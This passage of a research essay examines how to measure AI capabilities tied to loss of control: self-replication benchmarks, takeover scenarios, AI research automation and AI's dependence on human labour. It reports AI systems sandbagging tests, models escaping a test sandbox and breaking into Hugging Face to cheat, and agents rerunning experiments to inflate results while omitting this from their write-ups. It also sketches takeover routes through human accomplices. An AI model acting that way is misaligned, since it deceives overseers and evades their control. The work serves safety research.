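The three zeros are limited evidence about AI testing as a whole. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding tests, some of which might have counted towards AI research. They also studied sets of written questions, which can't show whether a system can copy itself. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had already built a practical test of self-replication by then, and most leading developers now test new models for some of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, according to Bengio and colleagues. We can fairly conclude that scores on these popular question sets, good or bad, reveal almost nothing about loss of control.

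### Tests built for the empty rows

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench test, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into tasks, much as O*NET divides a job. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's files out of the developer's control, getting the copy to run on other computers, and keeping it running there. The institute reported that the best of seven models passed 15 families, or 9 in their hardest versions, and that no model could do every part of self-replication.

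A system passes a family if it has more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). A pass is therefore a useful early sign of an ability, but it doesn't show that the system would succeed reliably with only one try.

*SOCK* (2025), which came out a month after Bench-2-CoP, tests replication and persistence through a computer's command line. It assigns each task a replication level and a persistence level, then combines the results into one score. It was designed as an end-to-end test because no standard one existed. More recently, Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reported on trials by Palisade Research in which AI agents hacked remote computers and copied themselves onto them. Because progress has been that fast, RepliBench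 results from early 2025 don't show what current systems can do.

A model's situational awareness affects how far tests of its other capabilities can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now often recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A system has more reason to hide that it can break into a server than that it can reconcile invoices, so failure on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of inability than failure on an office task.

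Hacking tests, by contrast, have become too easy for models. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), a co-founder of the security company Armadin says its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. He adds that the field is still far from measuring whether a system could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells attack testing, so it benefits from this view, but *CyScenarioBench*, from another security company, Irregular, also reports that existing benchmarks are becoming saturated. Irregular built its benchmark around whole multi-stage campaigns because isolated tasks can't show how one step depends on another.

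### Tracking capabilities against takeover scenarios

Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, announced a website that tries to combine such scores into a picture of how close AI is to taking over. Two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, run it. TakeOverBench starts from the nine capabilities in the 2023 list and links them to four scenarios:

- AI uses weapons of mass destruction, which requires seven capabilities.
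- AI persuades and manipulates people on a large scale, which requires six.
- AI systems in powerful positions collude, which requires long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.
- AI improves itself until humans can't control it, which requires only AI development.

The last scenario seems to require too few capabilities. A system that was rapidly improving itself would still have to keep its developers from stopping it, unless they were willing to let it continue.

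For each capability except deception, the site shows the best score on a benchmark. These were the figures in about April 2026, from TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*:

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
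| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR Horizon Benchmark | 12% | 4 |

The percentages use different scales, so 85% for situational awareness doesn't mean that AI is 85% of the way to a dangerous level, or that it is further along there than in hacking. Some of the benchmarks are also only loosely related to the capabilities they represent. ForecastBench, for example, tests predictions about world events. Shevlane and colleagues suggested forecasting as one sign of political skill, but predicting an election is very different from influencing one.

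Several scores are also old. TakeOverBench's *Self-proliferation* shows RepliBench results rising from 13% for GPT-3.5 to 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The line then goes flat because nobody had added newer models, which a reader could easily mistake for a halt in progress. The launch post, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, acknowledges this problem and adds that researchers don't know at what level each capability becomes dangerous and don't always know how to measure it.

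The best scores also belong to different systems, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so together they may describe a system that does not exist. Combining them could make the danger look greater than it is, although Shevlane and colleagues point out that one AI system may be able to get missing abilities from another.

### Why averages mislead

Someone might be tempted to summarise such a table with an average, as studies of AI exposure do for occupations. For a plan in which every step has to work, this is a bad summary. Suppose that a plan has five steps and an AI system's success rates on them are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.78, which sounds impressive. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is

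0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15

Now suppose that the system improves only on the last step, from 0.2 to 0.9.

| | Last step at 0.2 | Last step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Chance that all five succeed, if independent | 15% | 66% |
| Possible range without independence | 0% to 20% | 60% to 90% |

The average rises by less than a fifth, while the chance of completing the plan more than quadruples. Someone who watched only the average would see modest progress just as the main obstacle disappeared. Raising one of the first two steps from 0.95 to 1 would hardly have changed the chance of completing the plan.

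Independence is a strong assumption. A poorly defended target may make several steps easier at once, and a careless early step may ruin the later ones. But the last row of the table shows that the conclusion holds even if the steps aren't independent. The whole plan can't succeed more often than its hardest step, so the first figure can't exceed 20%. In the second case, the five failure rates add up to 40%, so at least 60% of attempts must succeed. These limits assume that each step is as easy in the middle of the plan as it was in a separate test, and the dependence between steps that Irregular describes is a reason to doubt that.

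In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues similarly argued that loss of control would require a system to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, which they judged to be beyond the systems of the time. Part of that judgement was soon out of date. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges, moved between systems, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

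In this case, AI completed a chain of hacking steps outside the laboratory. Separate test scores could not have established that it could do this. The case still falls far short of a lasting loss of control, and it doesn't show that the models could have kept themselves running against determined opposition.

The calculation also assumes that the AI system must perform every step itself. Shevlane and colleagues note that users may supply a missing capability, or the system may outsource it to other people, such as crowdworkers. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. This is a serious barrier for a system acting alone, but a human accomplice, whether willing, paid or deceived, would make it much easier to overcome.

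Human help can also fail, though. Suppose the system in the example replaces its weak fifth step with four others: finding a person, persuading them, paying them, and having them do the job. If each works 90% of the time, the replacement succeeds 66% of the time, and the whole plan about 48% of the time (0.73 × 0.66). This is lower than the 66% for a system that can do the fifth step itself, but more than three times the original 15%, even though the AI is no better at that step. Persuasion and access to money can therefore matter more than the missing ability. The person may also become suspicious and report the request, which gives defenders a chance they wouldn't have if software did everything.

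How much a missing step protects people also depends on who is trying to complete the plan. CSIS describes an actor's resources as a ladder, and the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible as a gate. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, such as trained staff, materials and money, so AI may need to supply only one more. A novice needs many more, and an AI system acting alone has only what it can obtain for itself. Marking a step only as "AI fails at this step" leaves out these differences, so a map should also record whether a person could do the step instead and whether that person would have to know its purpose.

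## A task list for AI research itself

Of the dangerous capabilities that safety researchers track, AI development could do the most to speed up the others. An AI system that does AI research could help build a successor that is better at hacking, persuasion, planning and AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as the point at which a system fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor. The company says that AI hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI has conceded it doesn't yet know how to reach it safely.

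If AI research speeds up, a map of what AI cannot do will go out of date sooner, and people will have less time to act on a warning. Oversight may also fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers would produce more code, experiments and decisions to check. People who hand over the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to do the checking.

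Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, AI tools can help with the checking, and researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on review. How much automation would speed up research is unclear, since experiments need computing power as well as ideas. To settle these questions, researchers need to know which parts of AI research are already automated.

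### From one vague task to more than sixty

O*NET's task descriptions are too broad to help much here. The first task it lists for Computer and Information Research Scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That could mean fixing a bug in a training program, designing a chip or deciding what kind of model to build next. AI already fixes many bugs, but that doesn't show it can set a company's research direction.

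In June 2026, Denain, Kwon and Ho published an alternative through Epoch AI, based on a literature review and brainstorming. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories that follow the research cycle, then into subcategories and more than sixty tasks. They split a task if its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. They also divided work more finely where it requires "taste", meaning judgement about what is worth trying, such as whether to use a new training recipe on a larger scale. They did this because experts disagree about how soon AI will have taste.

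The splitting rule suits a map of missing abilities because it separates the parts of a task that AI can do from the parts it can't, which O*NET's statements often combine. But the rule requires the list's writers to guess which parts AI will master first, so they will need to split some tasks again when they guess wrong.

The fourth category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and operating finished systems. Its three subcategories are keeping large computer clusters healthy, keeping the service that customers use reliable, and monitoring runs. Staff who monitor runs watch training and evaluation runs, catch problems, and fix faulty runs. Chan and colleagues write that monitoring a large training run relies on rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and that there is little data on how well AI helps. Monitoring therefore seems to involve a good deal of tacit knowledge, even though it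 happens entirely on computers.

Epoch's list rates each task from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it. The examples below illustrate what each rating could mean when monitoring a run in which the model's error rate suddenly jumps. Epoch has not rated these examples itself.

| Rating | AI's part in the task | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, and it would add nothing | An engineer watches the charts alone |
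| 1 | Occasionally handy | The engineer asks a chatbot about an error message |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the work | AI plots the readings, and the engineer looks for the cause |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | AI searches the logs as instructed, and the engineer chooses a repair |
| 4 | Does most of it from a general request | AI finds the fault and prepares a restart, which the engineer approves |
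| 5 | Does it with little or no human involvement | AI repairs and restarts the run overnight |

Only a rating of 5 comes close to describing an automated task in the strict sense. A list with an average rating of 4 might contain no tasks that AI does without people. The step from 4 to 5 may also depend more on a company's approval rules than on what AI can do. A rating of 0 covers both "not used" and "adds nothing", which a safety map would need to keep separate.

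### Forecasts that follow what is easy to measure

Denain, Kwon and Ho made their list because they think forecasters rely too heavily on whatever is easiest to measure, which they call "streetlighting". Forecasters often extrapolate the inputs to AI, such as computing power, but must then guess how much computing power it would take to match the best human researchers.

The other main example is METR's time horizon. Like Mertens and colleagues, METR's researchers fit a curve relating an AI system's success rate to the time a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon is the length of task, measured in that person's time, at which the system would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can work unattended for two hours. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon, and at 80% the best model's was 1 hour and 10 minutes when Chan and colleagues were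 writing, early in 2026.

The *AI 2027* scenario extended the trend in time horizons to predict when AI would become a "superhuman coder" and later automate AI research. Denain, Kwon and Ho object that the tasks behind the measure leave out much of what researchers do. Adapting a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. The tasks can also become too easy. A post by Chan's team, also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, lists METR's benchmarks among those that saturate quickly, although METR designed them not to.

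An easy measure could still give a good forecast if AI's harder research skills improved at the same pace as its coding. A task list can't show whether they do, but it shows which skills a rising score covers and which nobody has tested. If people rated the tasks repeatedly, they could also track a new trend, the share of research tasks that AI has automated.

That trend would need careful interpretation. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate most research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the research direction, limits the pace of the whole process. On a list of sixty tasks, automating that last activity would raise the automated share by less than two percentage points, but it might dramatically accelerate progress.

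Denain, Kwon and Ho admit their ratings are quite subjective, and that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to set off runaway progress. Some tasks on their list may be unnecessary, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos, and new tasks may appear. They also acknowledge that AI might advance in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks "would completely miss the action". This last limitation is the most serious for a warning system, because the ratings could stay low while AI research sped up.

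### What happens when AI tries to do research

Research also requires coordination between tasks, and a test of a whole project can show whether AI manages it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to discover a technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, as the technique to match. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI. Without internet access, they had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing method.

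Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the techniques after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models nonetheless implied that they had succeeded. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This is a problem for oversight as well as productivity, because people have to check every result from a researcher that behaves this way.

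GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Carrying out an idea therefore seems to be an obstacle, as well as coming up with one.

InnovationEval so far covers only one discovery, SDPO, an idea that worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers who set out to beat a strong method would presumably not find anything as good, so a low score doesn't show that AI is worse than a typical researcher. But it is good evidence that these models could not reliably do the whole job.

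*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more impressive result for one part of research. It measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results once someone has set the problem. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI coder runs it. Human experts worked with the same coder under the same limits, including 40 hours of GPU time. The paper compares each model with the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks.

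A model's score is its compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the GPU time the model needed. If the expert needed 20 GPU hours and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months. The two rates can differ this much because later experiments usually bring smaller gains. Once progress has slowed, a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Reporting only the multiplier would therefore make AI's improvement look much faster than reporting final results.

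Jaffe and Sherburn also put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. They designed their tasks to have quick feedback and results that are easy to check, so Epoch's warning about streetlighting applies here too.

Deciding which approaches to pursue seems to be harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people later published in four areas of AI. The agents could find promising directions but fell well short of the human research communities, mainly because they had trouble turning those directions into the concrete approaches that people pursued. Agreement with published papers is an imperfect standard because an original idea would count against the agent. Still, the contrast with *TasteVal*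 supports Epoch's decision to divide taste into several tasks.

### How much research AI does inside the companies

The leading companies have begun to publish figures about their own work. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Fortune reports that the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day for AI agents by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the company's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Several agents can run at once, though, and OpenAI has not shown that research output rose by the same factor.

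Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. The simplest version of the model treats a researcher's output *Y* as a combination of code, *C*, and everything else, *N*, such as thinking and writing:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of *M* and everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of *U* = *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is √8, or about 2.8.

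This could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or if people now produce code they hardly need. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment, *M* falls to 4.4 and *U* to about 2.1. The calculation could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with it.

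Research progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites an estimate that progress grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, so multiplying output by 2.8 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.8. An eightfold rise in code may therefore less than double the pace of progress, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace.

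Kwa's figure of 50% for coding time is roughly the median of other people's guesses. *U* would be 1.9 if the true share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%. A detailed task list combined with records of researchers' time could replace this guess with a measurement.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that also tried to measure the benefit directly. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, the result can't reflect people choosing easier work for the better model. But the pilot covered only one task with a clear numerical goal, and it measured the gain from a newer model, not from AI as a whole.

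### Measures of oversight

None of these figures measures whether people still understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which cover AI's performance, staff surveys, daily operations and how companies are organised. Some, such as the number of researchers or the share of research spending that goes to computing, track how much AI does. Six that concern oversight are especially useful for warning of loss of control.

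| Metric | What the company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight | How often its monitoring catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research | Unprompted sabotage may look different |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run, and who checked it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI's work and on other activities | Hours don't show how careful the review was |
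| Defects | Faults in AI's work, what review it had, and when someone found them | Nobody can count faults they missed |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may be laxer than the rules |

Several of these metrics could improve on paper while oversight got worse. Suppose a company's agents write eight times as much code, but its staff spend the same hours on review. Each line then gets an eighth of the attention, so reviewers will probably find fewer defects per line even if the code is no better. Someone who saw only the defect rate might conclude that the company could safely reduce its checks. The hours spent on review would reveal the problem, as would a rise in defects found only after the code was in use. Chan and colleagues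 therefore recommend reading the metrics together.

They also acknowledge that many of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, so there may be little time to respond once a worrying trend appears. The companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. Outside organisations could check some of the figures, and governments could receive the more sensitive ones in confidence.

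*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies two further gaps. The tests of oversight measure whether monitoring systems catch sabotage, but not whether people understand the work. Companies now publish some measures of automation and oversight, but they have not proposed values at which they would limit automation. Without such values, a company can report a widening oversight gap without changing what it does.

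### Would similar lists work for other capabilities?

AI research is unusually well suited to a task list. People do it as a job and can describe much of it, and a few companies do most of the frontier work. Those companies also have records of what their AI agents do, so they could rate many of the tasks from evidence instead of opinion.

Hacking is the next most promising candidate. Professionals do it legally, and it has recognisable stages whose results are often easy to check. Epoch's splitting rule would divide O*NET's few attacking tasks further. For example, AI might learn to find a flaw in a program long before it can exploit it undetected. But criminals don't publish their logs, so the ratings would have to come mostly from tests.

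RepliBench already provides a similar list of 86 tasks for self-replication. No human has ever done this work, so its designers can't interview experienced workers to find missing steps and have to reason them out. A detailed list for biological weapons would also be useful, but publishing it could help people build them, so governments and specialists would need to keep it restricted.

The method works much less well for deception, persuasion and situational awareness. A system may use these abilities in almost any task, and they don't divide naturally into stages. To find out whether a model can recognise a test, researchers need to vary the signs that it is being tested, and a longer list of jobs would not help. Long-term planning is also a poor fit, because dividing a project into separate tasks removes the need to coordinate its parts.

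## The human work that AI systems still depend on

An AI system that could do everything in RepliBench would still run on computers that people build, power and repair. If all those people stopped work, the system and its copies would eventually stop too. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposes a milestone for when AI systems could keep running without those people. Nearly all the work that keeps AI running is somebody's job, so occupational data could help researchers estimate how far away that milestone is.

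### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra of METR defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would first have to maintain their equipment by repairing power lines and replacing failed chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Eventually they would need new science to get around shortages of materials and energy. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked these abilities at the time, but she thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

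AI might be able to run a power station and still depend on people, because if people have kept that work for themselves, there may be no robots on site to take over when they are gone. Cotra likes that her definition requires more than ability, because she expects the delay between ability and automation to be short. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work as soon as AI could do it, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years. Researchers could test that forecast by using task records from these firms to measure how long they take to automate a task after AI is first shown to be able to do it.

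The self-sufficiency milestone matters most directly for human extinction, since an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would also bring about its own end. This would not restrain a system that didn't care about its survival or misjudged what it depended on. The milestone is less closely tied to other kinds of takeover. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could firmly control the world while people still did essential physical work. AI might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards.

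### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the road to independence into three milestones, which apply to any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** Without people, the machines could still produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** Removing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** Removing the people would increase output, because they only get in the way.

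Cotra argues that no major sector has ever reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what farms produce, but they would sit idle without people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a modern chess program.

She applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything from chip factories to power plants. In the first half of 2026, she thought AI agents left to do research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. But she expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills quickly, so automating production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Adequacy will be hard to observe in either field, because no company would hand over all its work as soon as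 AI could just barely do it.

Adequacy in production also falls a little short of self-sufficiency. Suppose AI runs on 10 million chips that each last five years, and factories make 10 million more a year. If output fell by 90% without people, the factories would still make a million chips a year, which counts as adequate. But that rate could keep only 5 million chips in use at a time, so the AI population would shrink and then level off.

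### Hands, repairs and the number of robots

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is fifty years.

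Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots mainly lack good hardware or good software. Lee emphasises the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing humanoid robots much more useful without hardware changes. Trials of household robots give her view some support, since Figure's humanoids did far better after training on recordings of people. But tidying a living room requires a less sensitive touch than fitting a delicate part, so Lee could still be right about harder repairs. He also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

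Lee's second argument is that robots are less durable than people. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small delivery robots already worked well, and he concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins slowed their spread, although he says he can't be sure.

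Others expect robots to be cheap enough for this not to matter. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That result depends heavily on the robot's speed and reliability. At human speed, the robot does $5,040 worth of work a week. At a quarter of that speed it would do $1,260 worth, and with a weekly repair bill of $2,000 it would never pay for itself. Profit matters here because Cotra's forecast relies on companies installing the robots before an AI takeover, although AI systems might not care about profit afterwards.

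Lee and Cotra also differ on how many robots AI would need. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks that millions of bodies could sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs says America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* that the bank projects a market of 1.4 million humanoid robots in 2035, up from 20,000 in 2025, doubling about every 20 months. If that pace continued, the market would reach 100 million in about 2045, close to the earliest date that Lee finds plausible. If the market instead doubled every year from 2025, it would pass 1.4 million in 2032 and 100 million in 2038. *The industrial explosion* argues that robot factories could grow that fast, but only once AI has automated all cognitive work.

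Lee doubts that humanoids will spread so widely, because a specialised machine with a human helper is usually cheaper. A robot bolted to the factory floor can do 90% of a task if someone carries the parts to it. He expects such machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave people with the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the rest too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, while Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

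### What chip workers know

Even with enough robots, AI might not know how to run a chip factory. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

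Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may also become good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. It might do a new task badly at first and then improve by trial and error.

Lee questions how large the profit would be. He assumes that chipmakers have already automated most routine work and that people remain largely to fix machines, so replacing them would save wages without making a factory much faster. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, answer that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and new plants in America have trouble finding trained staff. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. If a shortage of people with the right know-how limits how many can be built,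 companies have a strong reason to record that know-how.

Cotra's argument about incentives is stronger, at least for the chip factories. Lee's thought experiment removes everyone at once, whereas AI would probably work beside the experts for years first. But neither offers data on how much of the knowledge AI could learn that way, and Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Trial and error is also expensive when each failed attempt can ruin wafers or damage a machine. Collier adds that the incentive may be weaker for the thousands of components further up the supply chain. Cotra's case for those suppliers again depends on general-purpose robotics, which doesn't yet work well.

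### Routes that bypass robots

AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects but are far from building a bird that can land on a branch.

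This disagreement is hard to settle because hardly anyone has studied how difficult such technologies would be to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but have neglected this physical side. It recommends defining one technology precisely, stating assumptions about the AI (such as the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control), and estimating how long those workers would need to build it.

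Forecasts of this type have sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes to illustrate the point, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed forecasts. It knows of only one public study that does what it proposes. In that study, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that the system could double in size within weeks. This is useful evidence about energy, but it doesn't show that AI could make self-copying machines.

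If such a route exists, the number of people AI depends on would be a poor warning sign, because it might stay in the millions until the new technology worked and then fall very quickly.

### How many people does AI need?

Full self-sufficiency would come late, so Cotra and Lee also discuss weaker milestones. In one, people could wear cameras and earpieces while AI told them what to do, so the work would no longer need specialists. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. *The industrial explosion* also predicts that AI will direct human workers before robots replace them, because this step requires advances only in cognitive ability.

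Cotra asks whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee says no, because the remaining work is spread all over the world. Someone has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the building, and if AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He first guesses that it would need tens of millions, but later says he doesn't know whether the number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

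Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI production chain, count the people it needs and track how the number falls. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions. She thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million, 100,000 or 1,000. Once it is down to thousands or hundreds, AI could take over with the help of a small group of people who sided with it, willingly or under coercion.

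Nobody appears to have published such a count. Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain covers 109 stages, 213 dependencies between them and 394 sites. It marks 32 chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The atlas would help a researcher decide which workplaces to include, but it maps places, not people. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) uses ChatGPT as a case study and divides the chain into infrastructure, preparation, deployment and electronic waste. This scheme includes people's work preparing data and disposing of old equipment, although AI could probably keep running for some time without either.

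### Building the count from occupational data

Researchers could make a first estimate from data that governments already collect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a National Employment Matrix, which shows how many people in each occupation work in each US industry. If *E*ᵢₒ is the number of people in industry *i* and occupation *o*, *a*ᵢ is the share of the industry's work that serves AI, and *u*ₒ is the unautomated share of the occupation's working time, the number of full-time posts that AI still needs is

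*N* = Σ *E*ᵢₒ × *a*ᵢ × *u*ₒ

The last factor would come from combining a map of O*NET's tasks with estimates of how long each task takes. CEPR's *The employment impact of curtailing fossil fuel use* did similar arithmetic with industry headcounts and occupational data to estimate how many workers had skills that wouldn't transfer to other jobs.

The table applies the formula to part of the US industry that makes chips and other electronic components. The headcounts are Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from about 2024. The unautomated shares are invented, and so is the assumption that 20% of the industry's work serves AI.

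| Occupation | Jobs in the industry | Serving AI (20%) | Unautomated share of time | Posts still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 62,660 | 12,532 | 60% | 7,519 |
| Engineering technicians | 25,370 | 5,074 | 80% | 4,059 |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 6,950 | 1,390 | 95% | 1,321 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 1,960 | 392 | 90% | 353 |
| Total | 96,940 | 19,388 | | 13,252 |

A researcher would have to decide what "unautomated" means. If it covers every task that people still do, *N* is the number of posts that AI depends on today. If it covers only tasks that AI has failed in tests, *N* is the number it would depend on if companies used everything AI can already do. The difference is how far *N* could fall without any new AI abilities, so publishing both would be best.

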